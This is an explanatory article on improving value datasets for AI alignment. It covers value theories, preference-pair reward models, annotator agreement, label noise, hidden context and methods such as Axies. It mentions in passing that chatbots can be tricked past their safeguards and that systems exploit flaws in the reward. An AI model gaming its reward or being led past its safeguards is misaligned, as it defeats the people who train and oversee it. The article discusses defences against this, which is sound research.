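# Data-centric AI for value alignment: building, maintaining and testing datasets of human values

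## What data-centric AI means and what a value dataset contains

In data-centric AI, developers improve a machine learning system by systematically improving its training and test data, while keeping the model fixed or nearly so. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit the data. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Applying data-centric AI to value alignment means improving value datasets, which are collections of records that express or label human values and that developers use to train or test AI systems. A record might be a survey answer, a judgement about an everyday scenario, a choice between two chatbot replies or a written rule of conduct.

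Much alignment research is algorithm-centric. Researchers look for better training objectives, or better ways to turn human feedback into a score, and take the feedback data as given. A data-centric researcher asks where the feedback came from, whether it was right when it was collected, whether it is still right, and how to check.

### Work on data, work on models

The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) defines data-centric AI as a framework to develop, iterate and maintain data for AI systems. In the older, model-centric approach, researchers keep the dataset fixed and try different model designs. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, whose campaign made the term "data-centric AI" popular, reversed this approach in a competition where entrants could change only the dataset. "Data-centric" differs from "data-driven", which describes teams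 that use data to guide their decisions but may still spend all their effort on the model.

The survey divides the field into three goals. One is training data development, which means collecting raw material, labelling it, cleaning it, reducing it to the useful part and augmenting it with altered or synthetic examples. Labelling is the delicate step for values, because there may be no right answer to whether a remark expresses loyalty in the way there is to whether a photograph shows a cat.

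Zha and colleagues class test data as inference data, which covers everything a model receives as input after training, including prompts, the texts people give a language model to respond to. A good test set yields more than one overall score. A developer can look at only the items that concern one group of people to see whether the model does worse on them. The developer can also write items that deliberately differ from the training data to see whether what the model learned carries over. For example, a model that learned from the judgements of American office workers might be tested on scenarios from Indian villages.

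Data maintenance continues after the first release and involves inspecting the data, measuring its quality, repairing errors and keeping it retrievable. It deserves more attention. In *Data-centric AI*, a shorter companion paper, Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) observe that most earlier research went into training data, with test data and maintenance comparatively unexplored. They also expect progress from designing data and models together, since the best data for one model may not be the best for another. Holding the model fixed is therefore mainly a way for a developer to see the effect of a change in the data.

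### What counts as a value

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Values are more general than attitudes and norms, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. For example, opposition to turbines on a particular ridge is an attitude that may stem from a value, such as care for nature or a wish to keep things as they are.

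In a later restatement, Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of their values' effect on everyday decisions. They become aware of their values when an action would serve one they cherish and damage another. This complicates data collection, because a person may act on a value for years without being able to report it.

Computer scientists have adopted much the same concept. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes values as the abstract motivations that drive opinions and actions. A value system is the order of importance that a person or group gives to values, and researchers usually write it as a ranking, such as safety above freedom above wealth. For a group, somebody must choose how to combine the individual rankings. The same people can end up with different group value systems, because one method picks the ranking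 closest to the majority and another keeps the most dissatisfied member as close to the consensus as possible.

A context-specific value is a value that people name and define for one decision setting. In energy policy, for example, landscape preservation may determine how a village votes on a wind farm, though it would seem out of place on a list of universal human motives. Liscio and colleagues argue that general lists are too generic for practical applications such as policy design, partly because some basic values are irrelevant to some decisions and partly because the way people rank values can change with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

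This view is in some tension with Schwartz, for whom priorities characterise a person across situations. But Schwartz also holds that a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context, so both sides agree that context affects which values matter. They disagree about whether it also changes the order of a person's priorities. A dataset builder has to take a position on this, because if the records have no field for context, a person whose priorities change between settings will look inconsistent.

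### Schwartz's ten values and the moral foundations

Most value datasets need a list of labels, and the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory are a common choice. Each value has its own motivational goal. Schwartz derives them from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so after self-direction the order returns to universalism.

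| Value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
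| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
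| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

Values close together on the circle have similar motives, and values further apart conflict more. Achievement sits beside power and across from benevolence, because seeking personal success tends to fit with seeking authority over others and tends to get in the way of helping them. Conformity and tradition share a single wedge, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite. Two axes summarise the circle, one contrasting self-enhancement with self-transcendence and the other contrasting openness to change with conservation. People do pursue opposing values, but in different acts and at different times.

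The circle also predicts that if an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the values in between will decline steadily from the first to the second. Schwartz illustrates how values relate to attitudes using the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 respondents rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition.

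Schwartz reports support for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. Individuals rank the ten values very differently, but the pattern of oppositions stays much the same. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items for local values that the list might have missed, and found no eleventh value. All this evidence comes from questionnaires, so it supports a shared structure in how people describe their priorities, but not necessarily in how they act.

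The division into ten values is less fundamental than their circular arrangement. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *VALUENET* that the circle is a continuum and that dividing it into ten is a convenience; a later version of the theory divides it into 19. Their dataset places hedonism under self-enhancement alone, whereas Schwartz has it straddle two regions. Labels near a boundary are therefore partly a matter of convention, and two careful people may well disagree about them.

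Developers also use the oppositions between values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes steering a model toward chosen values with steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's internal activity while it runs. Only a few such vectors work at once. The circle helps because a push toward one value also moves the response toward its neighbours and away from its opposites.

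Moral foundations theory, the other vocabulary that turns up often, starts from judgements of right and wrong. Its first version had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three hold groups together. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to revise the list, splitting fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (reward in line with contribution). A manager who gives every employee the same bonus satisfies equality but may violate proportionality. An older dataset with the single label "fairness" mixes the two, and no algorithm can recover the distinction from the labels alone, so someone has to relabel the texts.

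### Five forms of value data

The records below are invented. They all concern the same dispute, in which a village has to decide about a wind farm, so the differences between the forms are easier to see.

| Form | Invented record | Label or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled scenario | "Reporting a turbine owner who ignores the noise rules." Value in question: conformity | Yes, the act serves this value |
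| Labelled opinion | "I'd pay more for electricity if it kept turbines off the ridge." | Landscape preservation |
| Preference pair | Prompt: "Should our village accept the wind farm?" Response A sets out what residents stand to gain and lose. Response B tells them to accept it. | A preferred |
| Survey answer | "How important is it to you that old landscapes stay as they are?" Scale from 0 to 7 | 6 |
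| Written principle | "Where a question divides a community, explain what each side stands to lose before giving advice." | None |

ValueNet, the dataset of Qiu and colleagues, contains 21,374 labelled scenarios. The annotators who labelled them saw a short description of an act or event together with the definition of one Schwartz value and answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which the dataset stores as +1, −1 and 0. For a labelled opinion, the annotator instead starts from somebody's stated reason and identifies the value behind it.

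A preference pair doesn't show which value, if any, guided the annotator's choice. The annotator may have liked response A for its respect for the villagers or for its length. The survey answer is about an identified value, but the respondent gives it in the abstract, with nothing at stake. Liscio and colleagues regard such answers as often incomplete and hypothetical, and would rather infer values from what people do and how they justify it. The written principle gives a direction but doesn't specify how much weight it should have when it conflicts with another principle.

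### Where the records enter training and testing

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The value data at this stage are mostly unlabeled opinions and principles scattered through ordinary prose. The resulting model continues text fluently but isn't trained to do much else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained model the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

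Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer can fine-tune a model on text that carries value labels, or on responses written to fit a principle. *Model vs. User* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on text with Schwartz labels moved models toward a target value profile. The drawback is that the model then has the same profile for every user. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses survey ratings as training examples and tests the resulting model on survey questions kept out of training and on behavioural benchmarks. The benchmarks matter because a model could learn to answer surveys differently without changing its other behaviour.

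Developers mostly use preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preference pairs and train the reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Written principles can also be used to train a reward model. An AI judge reads a principle and picks which of two responses fits it better, producing a preference pair without a human annotator.

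Labelled scenarios can supply the score too. Qiu and colleagues trained several language models to predict the ValueNet labels and used one such model to reward a chatbot for staying in character. One of the predictors, BERT, got 61 per cent of the three-way labels right, which makes it an imperfect source of rewards for training another model.

The simplest way to test with a value dataset is to hold some records back. Qiu and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of ValueNet, used 15 per cent for checks during development and kept 10 per cent for the final test. With held-back preference pairs, testers can measure how often a reward model's choices match the annotators'. They can also ask a language model a survey question directly, or give human or AI graders a written principle to mark against.

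### How a preference becomes a score

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Lambert starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are the exponentials of two scores, rA and rB, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

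The probability that a judge prefers A depends only on how much higher A's score is than B's. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

The reward model learns its scores from the annotators' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset.

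Suppose 70 of 100 villagers prefer response A and 30 prefer B. The formula fits best when A's score is about 0.85 points higher than B's. This gap is the same whether the 30 pressed the wrong button or hold a different value system and chose B deliberately, because the formula gives each response one score and doesn't include who judged it. A developer who wants to distinguish error from disagreement needs to record who chose what in the dataset before training starts.

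### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement between annotators can flatter a dataset, because people who use one label most of the time will often coincide by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative for less. Take two annotators who read 100 opinions and mark whether each expresses landscape preservation. Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10. They split on the other 20, with each of them alone in saying yes to 10. Observed agreement is 0.80, which sounds respectable. But each annotator said yes to 80 opinions, so by chance alone they would agree on yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is 0.68, and

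κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375

If each annotator had said yes to half the opinions, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is, so no single threshold identifies good data. This example uses Cohen's kappa, which handles two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa handles more.

Four annotators judged each scenario in ValueNet. Their agreement was 64.9 per cent and Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, which implies chance agreement of about one third. Qiu and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least three of the four agreed. That is reasonable for a dataset of commonly held attitudes, but it makes the annotators look more united than they were. The researchers also released an expanded version that labels scenarios with less agreement "unrelated", so a scenario that split annotators between yes and no can carry the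 same label as one that has nothing to do with the value.

A low kappa may come from vague instructions, careless work or real differences in values, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. A high kappa shows that annotators were consistent, but they may still be wrong, because annotators with the same blind spot can agree perfectly.

### Build, maintain and evaluate

In 2023, Liscio and colleagues brought together data-centric AI and value inference, the process of identifying which values matter in a setting and how people rank them. They want strategies to build, maintain and evaluate the datasets used for this process. Building a dataset includes choosing the values, people and contexts, and labelling the data. Maintenance is needed because, in their view, a value list needs updating over time, and a representative set of the people affected should take an active part.

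Evaluation here means checking the dataset itself. Zha and colleagues place this under quality assurance, a part of maintenance, and treat test data, which is used to check the model, as a separate goal. The distinction matters for values because a model can score perfectly on a test set whose labels misrepresent the people they came from. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose inferred value system differs noticeably from that of her society. The difference may be real, but the list of values may also lack one she cares about, or the system may have misread what she did. Her agent has to check with her to find out. The paper sets an agenda and leaves the methods open. Its one concrete suggestion for the datasets is to use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked nodes, to record how values from different contexts relate.

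## Arguments for improving the data before the algorithm

In the spring of 2021, two studies and a talk drew attention to data that many developers had treated as finished. None of the three was about human values. Labels for steel defects and photographs can be right or wrong in a way that labels for a village's feelings about a wind farm cannot, so only part of the argument applies to value datasets.

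### How attention moved to data

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. They worked in fields where failures hurt people, such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. Of the 53, 92 per cent had experienced at least one data cascade, the researchers' term for a data problem whose harmful effects compound later in a project, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in the same project. For example, models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. The practitioners knew that data quality mattered, but their training and incentives favoured work on models. The percentages measure how common data cascades were in this group, but not how much they reduced accuracy.

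Test data also contained labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular image, text and audio datasets, then showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each. The crowdworkers confirmed about half of these as errors. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Correcting the errors did not change the existing rankings of models. But if the share of mislabelled ImageNet images rose by 6 per cent, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

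Andrew Ng dates his public campaign for data-centric AI to a talk on 24 March 2021. In a letter from the same day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he wrote that an AI system is code plus data, and that many teams would progress faster by working on the data, especially if they have fewer than 10,000 examples. *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021) describes a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 kinds of defect with a system that was 76 per cent accurate. Several teams adjusted the model for months without improving it. An engineer from Ng's company then worked on the data and passed 90 per cent in about two weeks. Among other problems, two labellers had drawn boxes around specks of lubricant in different ways. Ng founded the company whose success he describes, and there was no controlled comparison, but it is plausible that fixing inconsistent labels improved accuracy.

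His remedy is to have two people label the same items, see where they disagree, and rewrite the instructions until they agree. He adds that almost any standard is better than none. That is good advice for drawing boxes around lubricant, where people don't mind which standard is used, but they do mind when the labels are about values. If one annotator reads "I'd miss the old ridge" as landscape preservation and another reads it as tradition, a rule that picks one reading makes the labels more consistent but may erase a real difference in how people understand the remark.

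### The case for data-centric alignment

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, bring the argument to human feedback. They compare two ways of working on alignment:

| Aspect | Data-centric alignment | Algorithm-centric alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | The feedback data | Reward models and optimisation algorithms |
| Aim | Feedback that accurately reflects people's values, preferences and goals | Reward structures or theoretical guarantees that guide the system |
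| Main difficulties | Bias, unreliable feedback, collecting enough of it, and covering a diverse population | Systems that exploit flaws in the reward, robustness under uncertainty, combining diverse preferences, and theoretical limits |

Yeh and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume, as algorithm-centric work does, that feedback shows what people really prefer. People make mistakes, their judgements depend on context, and norms change after the data are collected. Feedback from AI judges carries the biases of the judging model. A well-designed algorithm can therefore fail by accurately learning flawed feedback.

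The researchers make the modest claim that data work complements algorithm work. This alone doesn't show that data should come first, because a bad algorithm can just as easily produce bad results from good data. An argument for putting data first needs more, such as evidence of flaws in the data that no algorithm can repair using the same data. Two small calculations help show whether such flaws exist.

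### When one label in five is wrong

Take the village again, where response A sets out the gains and losses from the wind farm and response B tells residents to accept it. Suppose 80 per cent of villagers truly prefer A, and each villager records the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, at random. Votes for A come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip:

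0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. The correct labels give a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the noisy labels give ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The noise therefore leaves A with the higher score but reduces the gap by almost half.

Random slips pull every share toward 50 per cent. If the flip rate is ε, the distance from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Here the factor is 0.6, so a margin of 30 points becomes 18. As long as the flip rate is below one half and the same for everyone, A and B keep their order.

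The size of the lead still matters, because developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard formula for the best compromise between score and penalty. With a penalty weight of one, training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by the exponential of A's lead in score. A model that initially gave both equally often would end up giving A four times as often as B with the correct labels, and about twice as often with the noisy ones.

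Labelling errors do more damage when they favour one side. Suppose 60 per cent of villagers prefer answer A, but answer B is longer, and 30 per cent of A's supporters choose B because its length makes it look thorough. If B's supporters all choose B, A's share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the reward model learns to rank B above A.

### When two groups disagree

Now suppose that everyone records their choice correctly. Half the village mostly wants a full account of the gains and losses, and 90 per cent of this group prefers A. The other half mostly wants a straight recommendation, and only 10 per cent of them prefer A. Pooling the votes gives:

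0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The score gap is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. Separate reward models would give gaps of +2.20 for the first group and −2.20 for the second. Almost everyone in this village has a clear preference, but a gap of zero would suit a village where people had none.

Yeh and colleagues ask for accurate and representative data. These votes are both, since every label is right and the whole village took part, but the dataset doesn't record who gave each answer. This case therefore supports a slightly different claim from theirs, that labels can be correct and still be insufficient.

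In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove that with hidden context, standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. In their model, this rule reflects how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it.

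They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. If 20 per cent of users have low incomes, including it gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user on average, but users would vote 80 to 20 to leave it out.

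### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

A larger sample reduces chance variation. With 100 noisy labels from the village, A's observed share would typically be within about 5 points of 68 per cent, and with 10,000 labels within about half a point. Collecting more labels would not move the share towards 80 per cent. In the village with two groups, more votes would only measure the even split more precisely.

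*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this for anonymous labels from people who must choose one of two responses. An even split could come from a group where everyone picks at random each time, one where half the people always choose A and half always choose B, or one where everyone finds the responses equally good but has to pick one. A developer might clean the labels in the first case, offer personalised responses in the second and ask a better question in the third. But all three groups produce identical data, so no analysis of the labels can determine which group they came from.

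Other kinds of data can distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice, such as the same person's answers to a question asked twice. In the village with two groups, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, but a person contradicts their own earlier answer only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. In the village that picks at random, both figures are 50 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, and that letting people abstain reveals the hidden ties. Repeating the question assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of recalling their first answer.

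Asking each villager the same question twice also helps with random errors. If every villager has a settled preference but gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, their two answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore calculate the error rate from how often the answers differ.

Repeated comparisons from the same user are also necessary for ranking AI models by average benefit to users. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from an earlier result that one comparison per user can be too few, however many users take part. They prove that, with good methods, halving the difference in average benefit between two models adds only a fixed number to the repeats needed from each user. Existing datasets often have few comparisons per user. A January 2024 dataset from LM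 Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### What a better algorithm can repair

A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation in the first case: (0.68 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.80. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues build this correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their noise-aware loss combines the penalty for the recorded choice with the penalty for the opposite choice, weighted so that the errors cancel on average. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, ordinary DPO performed clearly worse when the noise was high, and the corrected version was less affected.

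More data help once this correction is in place, but noise still increases the number of labels needed. It multiplies the theoretical bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20 per cent the factor is 1.67, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

The flip rate is harder to estimate. A developer who assumes 10 per cent in the village recovers a share of 72.5 per cent and a gap of 0.97. Assuming 30 per cent gives a share of 95 per cent and a gap of 2.94, which is more than twice the true gap and further from it than the uncorrected figure. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and tune it in practice. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the preference probabilities as uncertain and trains the model to cope with a range of them. This method improved on earlier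 versions of DPO when preferences were noisy.

These corrections don't help with the village with two groups, since correcting a 50 per cent share for random flips gives 50 per cent at any flip rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict even though the reward model was not given that information. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot past its safeguards.

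A wide range of scores shows a developer that people disagree about a response, but not who wants what. The range also depends on assumptions about how scores vary, because anonymous choices alone can't separate lasting disagreement from noise, as Saravanan and colleagues prove.

Algorithms matter even when the right data are available. In Aiyer and Shao's analysis, when the difference between models halves, a simple method that averages estimated scores needs at least four times as many repeats, while the better methods need only a few more. On balance, an algorithm can often correct a flaw in the data if the data include information about it, such as a flip rate, repeated answers or annotator identities. The best argument for starting with the data is that someone has to collect this information before an algorithm can use it.

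### Whether scale is enough

Ng himself says that at large internet companies with a hundred million images, he could feed noisy data to an algorithm and let the errors average out. Northcutt and colleagues note a common belief that deep learning is naturally robust to label noise. Averaging can work when only the majority label matters. If 68 per cent of the labels for a photograph are "cat", the majority is right and a developer needs nothing else. In value data, the share itself also matters because it shows how divided people are, and random errors distort it however large the dataset is.

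Averaging also fails when errors are systematic, and most of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed were of this kind. On the mislabelled items, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. If this carries over to values, a more capable model could learn its annotators' shared habits more thoroughly, including a bias towards long answers.

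### Papers that never define values

Both calculations assume there is a true preference to record, and that recording it captures what people value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers handle these assumptions. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that focused on value alignment. At least two members of the team read each of the 94 and answered a set of questions about it.

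The review found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in their place. It also found that 91 per cent didn't specify which group's values the system should follow, and 53 per cent treated values as static. The review builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic.

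The exact figures deserve some caution. Annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but the kappa was only 0.22. The sample also leans toward one branch of the field, since all four starting papers are about learning from human feedback. That work usually relies on preference data, so papers that cite it would be expected to use preferences too. The finding that most of these papers leave values undefined probably still holds, because 79 per cent is well above half.

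Developers can't count the wrong labels in a dataset, let alone correct them, without defining what the labels should record. For example, an annotator who prefers the longer response has made no mistake if the label should record which response people like, but the same choice may be an error if it should record which response respects the villagers' freedom to decide.

### Values that people work out in use

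A more radical objection is that no dataset can settle values in advance. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) regard values as situated, or shaped by context, experience, identity and local norms. On this view, people discover and negotiate what matters while they use a system, so alignment has to continue during use, with their active participation. Liscio had earlier called for data-centric work on value datasets, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

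Twelve people who used language models as research assistants took part in four workshops. Each first kept a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. In the workshops, they discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond, such as sliders and maps for adjusting the model. They mostly described the problems as unexpected answers or as task and social breakdowns, and rarely as abstract ethical violations. The values they identified included research integrity and sustainability. Some wanted the option of not using the model at all.

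The study gives good examples of concerns that a general list of values would miss. It is weaker evidence that values can't be recorded in advance, because the researchers started from that view and didn't compare a negotiated system with one trained on a dataset. It also had few participants, who came from the researchers' academic networks.

Even if the objection is right, a chatbot has to behave in some way before its first user corrects it, and developers need data to choose that behaviour. Negotiating values during use also leaves out people who are affected but absent. If a council officer asks a chatbot to draft the wind farm decision, the villagers are not part of the conversation, but a dataset could include their judgements. The objection does undermine the idea of a finished dataset. A diary entry that records the request, the response and what went wrong is also value data, and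 richer than a preference pair, but it may not predict what the same person will want next time.

### How large the effects are

The village figures are invented, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. If 80 per cent truly prefer A, a flip rate of 5 per cent reduces the score gap only from 1.39 to 1.21, while a rate of 40 per cent reduces it to 0.24. The effect of pooling depends just as much on the figures. If 85 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other preferred A, the pooled share would be 80 per cent and would describe both groups fairly well.

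Finding out which of these situations is typical requires measuring how often annotators make mistakes, whether their errors lean one way and how much groups really differ. Yeh and colleagues made a start by re-annotating part of a popular preference dataset. Even an accurate error rate wouldn't show how much improving the labels changes a trained model's behaviour, so developers also have to train the same model on the original and improved labels and compare the results.

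## How value datasets are built

Builders have to decide which fields each record will have before labelling starts. A complete record of one judgement about the village wind farm might look like the one below. The opinion and the annotator are invented, but the value and its definition come from a list that researchers made for a Dutch municipality.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "I'd pay more for electricity if it kept turbines off the ridge." |
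| Context | Village decision on a wind farm |
| Value | Landscape preservation: "Leave landscape untouched" |
| Stance | In favour of the value |
| Annotator | No. 12, village resident, aged 45–59 |
| Date | 3 June 2026 |
| Instructions | Version 2 |

Each record includes the opinion's stance, because someone who writes that a few wind turbines won't spoil the view is referring to the same value as someone who objects that they will. It also includes the definition's version number, so that later users can look up the definition the annotator saw. If a second annotator reads the same opinion, their annotation gets a separate record, so any disagreement stays visible.

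### Choosing the values

Someone building a value dataset can adopt a general list of values, such as Schwartz's ten, or derive a list from what people say about the decision at hand. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues describe Axies, a method for deriving such a list. A small group of annotators reads opinions on one topic and identifies the values behind them, while software chooses which opinions they read next.

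In the exploration phase, each annotator works alone. They read an opinion, consider what motivates it, and either add a value to their list, with a name and keywords, or revise an existing one. Nobody can read tens of thousands of opinions, so the software selects ones unlike anything seen so far. A language model turns every opinion and value into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each unread opinion, the software measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the opinions the group has seen and the values on this annotator's list. It then shows the annotator the opinion whose nearest neighbour is furthest away.

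Suppose the annotator has read opinions about noise and electricity bills. An unread complaint about humming at night might be at a distance of 0.1 from the closest opinion already read, and a remark about who will own the turbines at a distance of 0.6. The annotator reads the remark about ownership next because it differs more from the opinions already read. Annotators stop when several opinions in a row add nothing new.

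In the consolidation phase, the group merges its members' lists. The software shows the two most similar values, and the people who added them explain what they meant. The group then merges the two, rewords them or leaves them unchanged, and moves on to the next pair. Once the list stops changing, the group checks each value against Schwartz's description of values, except his requirement that values hold across situations. Finally, the group writes a defining goal for each value, which states what a person who holds it wants in this context.

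Six values researchers tried the method in two groups of three. Their material came from public consultations in the spring of 2020, in which people in the Netherlands chose between policy options and could explain their choices. It included 59,461 opinions on lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Exploration took each researcher a little over an hour per topic, and consolidation took each group about two hours. The thesis *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) reports that the groups started consolidation with 32 to 40 values and finished with 9 to 14.

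The two groups' lists of values overlapped but weren't identical. For Covid, one list had "economic prosperity" where the other had "economic security", and only one included "acceptance of misbehavior". Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because every value shared at least one labelled opinion with a value on the other group's list. This is a weak test, since one shared opinion out of 100 is enough to pass.

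There is better evidence that the lists suit their contexts. Two graduate students with a policy background rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. They rated Covid values highest for Covid decisions and energy values highest for energy decisions. For energy decisions, a randomly chosen energy value was 92 percentage points more likely to be rated above a randomly chosen Schwartz value than below it. The equivalent figure for Covid is 66 points. Two raters are very few, but these differences are large.

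Applying the values to opinions was much harder. The researchers gave 100 opinions per topic to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and analysed the work of 72 of them. Three workers labelled each opinion with each list of values. Liscio classes agreement between workers as poor when kappa, a measure of agreement, is below about 0.2. Agreement was poor for 26 of the 47 Axies values, and for Schwartz's ten values it was poor in 18 of 20 cases across two topics.

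Workers agreed most on concrete values. Kappa was 0.63 for landscape preservation, but −0.07 and 0.01 for autonomy on the two Covid lists. Broader definitions probably lower agreement too. On the second energy list, "nature and landscape", with keywords ranging from trees to noise, had a kappa of only 0.32. This comparison is rough because different workers used the two energy lists.

Workers also applied more labels when using the context-specific lists. They gave the 100 Covid opinions 172 labels from the context-specific list of nine values, compared with 113 from Schwartz's ten. Yet they had rated Schwartz's definitions as clearer than those of the energy values, so a definition can evidently be easy to understand but hard to match to what people write.

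In Axies, a few researchers interpret what thousands of people wrote, and all six in the trial were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead leaves the interpretation to the participants, who derive axes, the qualities on which to judge a model, such as helpfulness. In its trial, a group of MIT students and a group of professionals from India derived axes for an AI history tutor.

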